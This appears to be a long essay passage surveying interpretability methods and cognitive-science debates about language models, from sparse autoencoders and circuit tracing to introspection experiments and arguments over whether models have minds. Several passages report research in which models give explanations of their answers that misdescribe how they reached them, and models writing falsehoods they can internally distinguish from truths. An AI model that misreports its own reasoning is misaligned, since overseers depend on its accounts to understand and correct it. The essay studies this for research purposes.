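The main weakness of probing is that it can find information the model doesn't use. Elman's grouping of nouns and verbs had the same limitation. A powerful probe may also learn the task by itself. Davies and Khakzar give an extreme example, in which a language model writes captions based on the activity of an image network. The language model fits the definition of a probe, but its success does not show that the image network can write English. Researchers therefore often test whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels equally well. If it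 can, its success on the real labels is little evidence about the model.

### Activation patching

Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by changing that state. In activation patching, they save the activity of one part of a model while it processes one text, then paste it into the same part while the model processes another. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together perform some operation, and Davies and Khakzar give the example of a circuit that continues repeated phrases. In "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the circuit finds the earlier "Durs" and promotes "ley", which came after it. A model would normally continue "Thus, the argument must be val" with "id". If it writes "ley" after researchers paste in the circuit's activity from the first text, the circuit works as they thought.

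Researchers can also switch a part off by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many texts. The average is usually better, because other parts may rely on receiving a typical signal.

Neuroscientists do something similar when they damage or stimulate part of a brain, though they cannot insert a state from one moment into another as precisely. Like patching, these experiments can show that a part contributes to a behaviour, but not that it is the only part that does or that it does nothing else. The "Donkey Kong transistors" in Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study illustrate this limitation. Davies and Khakzar cite cases in which disabling randomly chosen parts of a network had a similar effect to disabling a carefully identified circuit.

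Attempts to remove information from a model can also fail unnoticed. In one study of BERT, researchers erased everything a simple probe could use to identify a property in one layer, but probes could often still identify it in a later layer. The model had evidently kept the information in a form the first probe could not detect.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who use a probe or a patch must decide in advance what to look for. They could instead examine units one at a time, but a typical unit responds to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain cells, many of which respond to mixtures of features.

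One explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across several units. Suppose a network has only two units for three concepts:

bridges: (1, 0)

rain: (−0.5, 0.87)

law: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies the activity by the concept's pattern, number by number, and adds up the results. If the text is only about bridges, the total is 1 for bridges and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative totals correctly leaves only bridges. If the text is about bridges and rain, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the total for each is only about 0.5. The scheme therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. It also makes single units misleading, since the first unit here responds to all three concepts.

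A sparse autoencoder is a network designed to recover such patterns when they are not known in advance. Researchers train it to reproduce a model's activity using a much larger set of units, nearly all of which must stay at zero at any one time. In the example, it would ideally end up with one unit for each of the three concepts. These units are called features, and researchers label each one by reading the texts that activate it most.

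In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from a version of Claude. One feature responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in pictures and in text in various languages. When the researchers strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into its answers to unrelated questions.

Sparse coding has a long history in neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse code on photographs of natural scenes, and the features it learned resembled the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex.

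The method's weak point is labelling. Davies and Khakzar point out that nobody knows how many of the millions of features are as easy to interpret as the one for the bridge. There are too many for people to label, so researchers use language models to write the labels and sometimes to check them, and one model's errors can add to another's. Researchers also have to label the features again for each new autoencoder.

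### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a related method to trace chains of steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a stand-in for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of the original units. For each prompt, they identified which features activated which others and diagrammed the most important ones. Because the stand-in is imperfect, they treated the diagram as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activity in the real model.

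For example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path handles only rough sizes, and a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another handles only last digits, and a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

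The model has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have, but the diagram contains no step like carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. Carrying is unnecessary because the rough estimate is close enough to rule out 85.

The two methods should lead to different mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry when adding 36 and 59 will answer 85, which has the right last digit but the wrong tens digit. A fault in the model's last-digit path should instead produce the right tens digit and the wrong last digit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the same last digit as 9 + 9. When they suppressed the 9 in 59, it answered 91, although the same reasoning would give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The account is therefore roughly right but incomplete.

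Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the features that produced the one-word answer and found the same ones as before. The model had used a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but otherwise it described the method taught in schools rather than the one it had used. In Pylyshyn's terms, the model and a pupil are weakly but not strongly equivalent on this sum, and anyone who trusted the model's own account would have missed the difference.

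The model uses the same features when nobody has asked it to add. The feature for adding 6 and 9 became active just before the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

Other researchers have found similar features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies individual units that track the last digit of a sum, its tens digit, or whether it is even. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a general addition circuit also made of parallel computations, each ambiguous without the others. Parallel paths are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Claude or to Anthropic's method.

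The method also produced evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts a line, even though it was trained to predict the next word. After a line ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", it wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

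These examples come from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and add that even these diagrams capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The estimate is their own judgement, and nobody has a correct description of Claude to check the diagrams against, whereas Jonas and Kording could compare their results with the known design of the chip.

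### Why the model described a different method

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often misreport the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice.

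Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by drawing on common beliefs about what causes what. They supported this with studies in which outsiders who knew only the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. Lindsey and colleagues account for Claude's explanation of how it does sums in a similar way. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to do them as training adjusted its weights to reduce errors, and nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method.

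Language models have made a mistake like the shoppers'. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations systematically left out what had determined their answers. In one, from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions to which the answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

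An explanation can be wrong about the process and still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its answers to similar questions, and finds that they do. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would do well on an easy version of this test, because it correctly implies that the model will answer 96 to 37 + 59, but it would be little help in predicting the model's mistakes.

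Nisbett and Wilson thought people usually know what they are thinking about or paying attention to, even if they do not know which processes led to a judgement. The addition case concerns a process, so it does not show whether a language model can report what it is currently representing.

### Injected concepts

Introspection in a language model is hard to test through conversation, because the model's training data is full of people describing their thoughts. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised an experiment that planted a known concept in a model's activity, so that the model's answer could be checked against it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method. Lindsey recorded the model's activity after asking it to talk about a certain word, then subtracted the average activity for other words, and the difference served as a pattern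 for that concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activity while it answered.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials with 50 different concepts. Lindsey also ran 100 control trials with no injection, and the model never claimed to detect one. If its true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, it would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of producing none in 100 trials. The 20 per cent success rate is therefore well above what false alarms could explain, although the model still failed on most trials.

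Lindsey checked some less interesting explanations for the models' reports of injections. An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question, but injecting the same patterns did not produce more yeses to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no. A model might also notice that it kept mentioning the concept and infer the injection from that, so Lindsey counted only answers in which the model reported an injection before naming the concept.

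The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. Lindsey also warns that other details in the answers, such as a remark that the injected thought was overly intense, may be invented.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the reply, it often said that it had meant the word, and it could make up a reason. Its answer about its intention therefore depended on its earlier internal state, which suggests some access to that state. The reason it gave was false, which is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's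 findings about people.

Follow-up work on other models has given mixed results. *Latent Introspection* (2026) studied a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. In its answers, the model denied that anything had been injected, but its internal activity showed clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI systems might introspect, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in the answers about which of nine concepts had been injected also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, still well short of the 3.2 bits or so needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts every time.

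Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that there is not yet enough evidence that language models can introspect. They say a test of introspection should be impossible to pass using only clues in the input, and should require the model to represent its own state, not merely be affected by it. They examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple programs with access only to the input did as well as the models.

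They also found that models could not reliably tell an injection from a manipulation of the input. The models may therefore detect that something is abnormal without detecting that the abnormality is in their own activity, just as a driver who feels the car shake may not know whether the cause is the engine or the road. Lindsey had suggested a detector of this kind as one possible mechanism. Models can name the injected concept, but this is weak evidence that they detect where the abnormality is, because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it anyway.

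Anthropic has since looked for internal states that a model can report without any injection. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small collection of patterns in Claude, each linked to a word. Claude can report these patterns when asked what it is thinking about, but is less able to report the rest of its activity. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between what people are thinking about and the processes behind it. A model could correctly report that it is thinking about a sum and still misdescribe how it does the sum.

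Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), published in November, reports that Lindsey's result "looked a lot like introspection". It adds that philosophers and psychologists still disagree about human introspection, which some consider an elaborate illusion. A month later, Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the experiments on a wide range of models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Explanations other than introspection could account for much of what the openly available models did. Outsiders cannot run these experiments on the leading commercial models, so Shiller thinks it is up to researchers with access to show that those models are different.

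### Cognitive interpretability

Researchers who run behavioural experiments on models have mostly worked separately from those who study models' internal activity. In December 2025, a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried to bring the two together under the name "cognitive interpretability". Its organisers wanted to describe the processes between a model's behaviour and its individual circuits, as cognitive scientists do for people. This kind of description roughly corresponds to Marr's algorithmic level.

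He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) had already argued that researchers were neglecting some of Marr's levels, since most interpretability research concerned the physical parts of a network, some concerned algorithms, and little concerned the problem the network solves. For example, they argued that before looking for a deception circuit, researchers need to define what counts as a lie by a language model and when lying would be useful to a model. Otherwise researchers may find a circuit that is active whenever a model writes something false, even by mistake.

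The addition case suggests how the two kinds of evidence could support each other. If the model combines a rough estimate with a last digit, its wrong answers should fall into two groups. A fault in the last-digit path should give an answer of about the right size with the wrong last digit, and a poor estimate should give an answer wrong by exactly ten. Researchers could check this by collecting the model's mistakes on thousands of sums, without looking inside it.

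Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, attempt the much broader task of mapping a language model's abilities. Neuroscientists have long divided the brain into regions according to what activates them. Sun and colleagues similarly took features from sparse autoencoders, mostly in Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, and grouped those that responded to similar tasks into 270 "parcels". One parcel, for example, responds to contradictions between two statements. The researchers then linked the parcels to abilities and arranged the abilities in four layers, from perception to application. They report that different failures, such as inventing facts or giving in to a user's opinion, disturb different parts of this map.

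The best evidence for the map comes from interventions, in which changing a parcel's activity tended to change the model's output in line with the parcel's label. When Sun and colleagues suppressed parcels linked to an ability, the probability of the right answer fell more than when they suppressed unrelated parcels. But they had used the effects of interventions to choose these links, so a strict test would need tasks that were not used to choose them.

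Some of the other evidence is weaker. The texts that most activated a parcel were more similar to one another (0.64 on average) than to the texts for other parcels (0.43), but this is expected if the features in a parcel were grouped because they respond to similar tasks. The researchers also describe 270 parcels as an intermediate scale, although 270 is near the top of the range they considered, which was 10 to 300.

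Sun and colleagues tested the four layers by training other models on artificial tasks. They found that practice at retrieving facts improved two-step reasoning, which supports the idea that the harder ability depends on the easier one. This does not show that the parcels in Gemma are organised in the same order.

The parcels also predicted people's brain responses to language better than conventional measures of a model's activity did. Sun and colleagues say this does not mean that the model and the brain are biologically equivalent. As Bowers and colleagues argued about vision, a network can predict brain responses well and still work quite differently from the brain.

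## Objections to treating language models as minds, 2023–2026

Researchers who look for beliefs, memories or plans in a language model use concepts that psychologists developed for people. Some critics think this is a mistake, whatever the experiments find. They argue that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have a psychology, that experimenters confuse it with the characters it plays, or that no machine could learn to think like a person in a realistic amount of time.

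Most of this dispute is separate from whether language models are conscious. Anthropic's researchers could study how Claude adds 36 and 59 without knowing whether it experiences anything, much as Gazzaniga and Sperry could learn what each half of a divided brain had seen without knowing what it was like to be either half. Even someone who accepts Searle's Chinese room argument can explain how the room produces its answers. The physicist Sean Carroll draws the same distinction in a podcast interview, *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026). Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, persuaded Carroll that language models think in some of the ways people do, but Carroll added that this did not make them conscious or morally responsible.

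### Agents or cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the idea that large models are intelligent agents and class them with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up information about supply and demand, so a buyer of tin can respond to a flooded mine without having heard about it. A language model sums up a huge body of text and also lets people rework it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues argue that people see an agent in a chatbot because they are used to learning from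 invented agents, and describe chatbots as "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit."

If this is right, what people have written may mostly explain a model's answer. For example, GPT-4's ratings of colours formed a colour wheel, but this may be better evidence about written English than about GPT-4. Jake Russin, a researcher at Brown University, describes a similar difficulty in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* (2026). Training a model to predict human language rewards it for mimicking human thought, so its human-like behaviour could come from principles it shares with people or only from imitation.

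However, some process inside the model has to turn the text into an answer to a new question, and the text does not show how that process works. A cash register is a tool for trade, but Marr could still ask what it computes and by what steps. Hutchins even explained a ship's crew and its charts as a single computing system. The cultural view is therefore compatible with explaining how a model works, as long as the explanation does not assume that the model has its own aims.

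Farrell and colleagues think language models have no agency. They say agents perceive a changing world, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals. They accept that a machine could do this in principle, since brains do, but in March 2025 they considered all existing systems very far from it. Farrell and Shalizi took the same position in *AI as Social Technology* (May 2026), calling it a "category error" to expect such models to turn into agents with motives of their own. Shalizi had gone further in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, where he denied that these models reason, plan, or have goals even in the way a thermostat does. He argued that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

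Some of these denials now look too strong. Claude 3.5 Haiku was planning, if only on a small scale, when it chose a rhyme before starting a line. Farrell and colleagues also blame invented facts on the models' lack of any conception of truth and falsity. Keller and Eisenmann describe a study in which Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained a probe on the activity of a small Llama model as it processed true and false statements. The probe could tell whether new statements were true or false with 94 per cent accuracy. This suggests that models may sometimes write falsehoods even when they can distinguish them from truths, although, like other probing results, it does not show that truth guides what the model writes.

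Farrell and colleagues also expected large models to be least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in their training data. That was a fair description of GPT-4's trouble with uncommon ciphers. It fits 2026 less well, because AI systems have now proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before. This may be partly because developers no longer train models only to reproduce text. Language models that earn rewards for solving problems can learn methods that were not in the text. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), which discusses the cultural view, gives an older example from the game of Go. The program AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose only once in 10,000 times, and it had learned the move by playing against itself.

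One way to test whether a thermostat has a goal is to open a window. If the heating comes on and the room returns to 20 degrees, it is useful to describe the thermostat as keeping the room at that temperature. Researchers can test a language model in the same way, by repeatedly blocking its route to a result. If it reaches the result by other routes, even past obstacles unlike anything in its training data, then researchers can predict its behaviour from its goal, and Shalizi's claim is wrong. This would not completely refute Farrell and colleagues, because the goal might come from the user, and they could still say that a model does not set its own goals.

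### The network and its characters

Shalizi's point about descriptions of agents resembles one that Murray Shanahan and colleagues made in 2023. They described a chatbot as playing a character, and argued that words such as "believes" and "wants" apply at most to the character. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot can play the same part without having chosen an object. Suppose it has said that its object is a small, furry animal, and the user gives up. It may say the object was a mouse, but if the user has it generate that reply again, it may say a hamster, which also fits its earlier answers.

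This is a problem for machine psychology because a test result could reflect the character instead of the network. Shah and colleagues cite research in which language models downplayed their cognitive abilities to fit the persona they were simulating. A model playing a young child may fail a false-belief task it would otherwise pass. Even when an experimenter does not ask for a character, the model still plays one, usually the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play.

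The objection is stronger for measurements of traits such as caution and friendliness than for measurements of ability. An actor who knows no mathematics cannot improvise a correct proof, even when playing a mathematician. Similarly, a language model's character can solve a problem only if the network can. Success at a difficult new task is therefore evidence about the network, although failure may only be evidence about the character. But a good actor can play either a cautious person or a reckless one, so a personality questionnaire given to a language model measures a character, and the researcher should say which one. The results can still be worth knowing, because the assistant is the character most users meet.

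Researchers can also test whether a chatbot playing twenty questions has chosen an object, by looking for activity that identifies one before the chatbot names it. If replacing that activity with the pattern for another object changed the final answer, the network would have made a choice. Language models can settle on a word in advance, as Haiku does when it rhymes, and a reasoning model can write down an object before the first question. Shanahan and colleagues' example therefore shows that a chatbot can play without choosing an object, but not that it must.

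### Judging machines by human standards

Even researchers who agree on what they are testing can misjudge it by treating it as human. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, illustrates this error with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling. The baby is probably happy, but the same expression signals terror in monkeys, and the robot is only moving its face as programmed.

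Mitchell's main cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered questions about arithmetic, clocks and playing cards by tapping a hoof, even when its trainer was absent. An official investigation in 1904 judged its abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse had been watching for tiny changes in the questioner's expression and using them to decide when to stop tapping.

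Mitchell thinks AI researchers too rarely look for such alternative explanations. Psychologists who study babies do it routinely. In 2007 one group reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only after being helped, and found that infants preferred whichever puppet appeared with the bouncing. The first group's lead author defended the original result, but in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

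Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call the opposite mistake anthropocentric bias. One form of it is to deny that a machine has an ability because it does not exercise it as people do. For example, Claude adds 36 and 59 without a step like carrying a 1, but it would be odd to conclude that it cannot add. It is harder to distinguish a different method from a trick like that of the horse Clever Hans. The difference is how widely the method works. Hans's method failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, whereas Claude's, which combines a rough estimate with the last digit, gives the right sum whenever the estimate is within about 5. Estimating that closely is harder with longer numbers, so researchers could use them to find out where Claude's method fails, or whether it switches to another.

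One of Mitchell's own experiments found that accuracy alone can make AI models look either better or worse at abstract reasoning than they are. Mitchell's group gave people and three models, including OpenAI's o3, puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and also state it. When the models received the grids as text, with numbers standing for colours, they stated the intended rule for about 70 per cent of the grids they got right, compared with about 90 per cent for people. Some of their other rules relied on the numbers, which a person looking at the grids would never see, so accuracy overstated their ability. When the models received pictures instead, they produced few correct grids, but this understated their ability because they sometimes stated the right rule and failed only by misjudging the size of the grid.

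The scores come from models that were current in 2025, so they are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. But a newer model could still get a grid right for the wrong reason, which is why Mitchell wants researchers to study mistakes and methods as well as accuracy. Mitchell lists a paper on separating performance from competence in such puzzles for the 2026 NeurIPS conference.

Keller and Eisenmann agree that researchers should be careful about applying human words to models, but they think many critics reason badly. Some critics infer that a model's internal processing must be simple because next-word prediction is simple. Keller and Eisenmann reply that evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Other critics assume that a system either thinks at the human level or doesn't think at all,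 so they take a single failure as proof that it doesn't. Keller and Eisenmann point out that people also differ in these abilities. Their argument rebuts these two reasons for denying that a model thinks, but it leaves open how much any particular model resembles a person.

Accusing critics of bias does not settle the matter either. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses an article that calls it anthropocentric to say that intelligence requires a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. The reviewer finds the charge unfair. It would be fair against someone who required a body only of machines, but someone who also requires one of aliens is at least consistent.

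### Alien or cousin

Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), published in August, reports that Mitchell regards AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms and that nobody yet has adequate ways to measure. Sripada prefers to call language models "cognitive cousins". He told Carroll that they share many of the side effects that psychologists use to study human thought. When people hear a list of words, they remember the first and last best, and one word tends to bring to mind the word that came after it. Language models show the same effects with lists in their prompts. They also have trouble with sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which readers tend to misread until they reach the last word. (It means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell.)

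Carroll took language models' odd mistakes as evidence that they do not think like people. The models were notorious for miscounting the letter R in "strawberry", which Sripada attributed to their receiving text as tokens. Carroll then gave another example, in which someone 500 feet from a car wash asks whether to walk or drive there. The models answered that the person should walk, even though the car has to be there. Sripada admitted that he had been about to give the same answer.

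Sripada's best evidence comes from his laboratory's version of the Stroop task. In the original, people name the colour of a printed word's ink, and they are slower if the word is "red" and the ink is blue, because they read the word automatically. The laboratory gave Gemma 2B, a small Google model, a rule that swapped red and blue, followed by text such as "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is". The habitual answer is "red", but the rule requires "blue". Sripada reports that different pathways in the model promoted the two answers. Extra training on the habit strengthened the habitual pathway, and a very long rule weakened the rule-following pathway. Both changes worsened the model's results only when the rule and the habit conflicted. One would expect similar changes in people.

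This is stronger evidence than a matching score, because it concerns how two processes compete. The model was trained only to predict text, with no later training as an assistant, so the effects are unlikely to belong to an assistant character. The effects also bear on the suggestion in *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) that if language models think at all, they probably do so purely by association. In Gemma, a rule stated once in the prompt could compete with a strong association. But one small model's behaviour with colour words is a narrow basis for conclusions about thought in general.

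Lappin (2026), however, reviews work on language and real-world reasoning in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* and concludes that models often perform impressively while handling language differently from people, and that they are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. This does not contradict Sripada's results, since a system can resemble people in how it remembers a list but differ in how much practice it needs.

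It makes more sense to compare language models with people one process at a time than to call a whole model "alien" or a "cousin". *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models develop specialised parts, as human minds seem to. It argues that a feature found in systems shaped by different pressures probably reflects a general principle of intelligence. But the pressures are not entirely different, because people wrote the training data. Researchers could train networks on data that no person produced, such as weather records or protein sequences. If these networks remembered the beginning and end of a list best, as people do, imitation of human writing could not be the reason.

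### Whether learning to think like a person is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that learning human-like thought from data is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so steeply with the size of the problem that no computer could handle large cases. They object to treating present-day AI systems as minds and call these systems decoys, but they consider the idea that thinking is computation useful to cognitive science.

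Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof. An imaginary engineer has data on situations and how people behave in them, and wants a method that will find a program that behaves suitably in new situations. The program must not exceed a certain length, and it need only do somewhat better than chance:

chance of a suitable response ≥ (suitable responses ÷ possible responses) + ε

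If 5 of 100 possible responses are suitable, a random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the program has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε. The margin may shrink as the situations become more complex, but not too fast. The engineer's method doesn't even have to find such a program every time.

Van Rooij and colleagues then use a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. The input is a set of strings of ones and zeros, each labelled 1 or 0. Either a short program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than chance, and the task is to say which. If the engineer had a fast learning method, one could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviour", then test the program it found on new strings. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. The method would solve an intractable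 problem quickly, so no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy objects that the engineer's method only has to work on human behaviour, whereas the strings in the proof could come from anywhere. For example, they might be the output of a secret code, which a method suited to human behaviour could not learn. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, which computer scientists already knew. To show that the proof goes wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with photographs labelled by whether their average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that this trivial task is intractable too.

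Real learning methods also start with useful assumptions. The shared weights of a convolutional network, for example, help it learn about photographs but would not help with a secret code. Human behaviour has a lot of structure too. Chess players nearly always follow the rules.

The proof might be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any procedure, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a code. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have limited memory and work through long procedures on paper. If the data include the written steps, learning may become much easier.

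Guerzhoy acknowledges not having shown that human-like thought can be learned. Settling the question mathematically would require defining human-like behaviour exactly and proving something about that behaviour in particular. The theorem's low standard counts against using it as a practical limit, because language models respond suitably in conversation far more often than random choice would, and Centaur predicted people's choices better than specialised models did. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem is about how difficulty grows with size, so success at one size does not refute it, but in that case the theorem also does not limit what a system of that size can do.

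Landgrebe and Smith (2026) offer a different argument for impossibility in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and they attribute many high benchmark scores to contamination and badly designed tests. These problems are real, but contamination cannot explain a proof no one had found before. Such proofs are still weak evidence for or against their main claim, which concerns open-ended environments. A better test would be long, unsupervised work in changing environments.

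Even a successful proof of impossibility would not undermine the case for explaining language models. It would show that the models are not human-like, but Ku and colleagues never assumed they were. The proof would matter more to anyone who treats a model as a theory of human thought. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns psychologists against doing so, observing that AI has a history of confusing artefacts with theories of cognition.

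### What a working machine shows about thought

In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* (2026), Sripada draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same machines. He observes that most scientists have long believed the mind is physical but have had no idea how its most impressive abilities work. Descartes wrote in 1637 that a machine might utter words but could never rearrange them to answer whatever people said to it. More than three centuries later, Chomsky thought nobody had come any closer to explaining this ability. For example, a student who passes a clown juggling phones on the way to class will have something to say about it, but no list of rules seems able to predict what the student will say.

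Fodor was equally pessimistic about general reasoning, because what a person thinks next may depend on anything they already know. Someone who hears a noise downstairs may think of burglars, the cat, the wind, or the friend who has a spare key. Fodor's "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science" holds that the more global a process is in this way, the less anyone understands it.

Language models now converse freely and reason about a wide range of subjects. Sripada takes them as proof that there is at least one mechanical way to do these things, whether or not people do them the same way. Keller and Eisenmann similarly argue that a network can learn symbolic reasoning without being designed to, citing the circuit that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They call it premature to dismiss the possibility that language models understand.

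Language models are stronger evidence against Descartes than against Chomsky and Fodor. Descartes said that no machine could respond appropriately to whatever was said to it, which language models now do. Chomsky and Fodor said that nobody could explain this ability, and building a machine that nobody can explain does not prove them wrong. Sripada concedes that "Building is not understanding", but points out that researchers can inspect, damage and retrain a working system in ways they cannot with a person. So far they have used this advantage mostly on short tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming a capital. It would count against Fodor's law if someone could explain how a model selects, from thousands of stored facts, the ones relevant to a noise downstairs.
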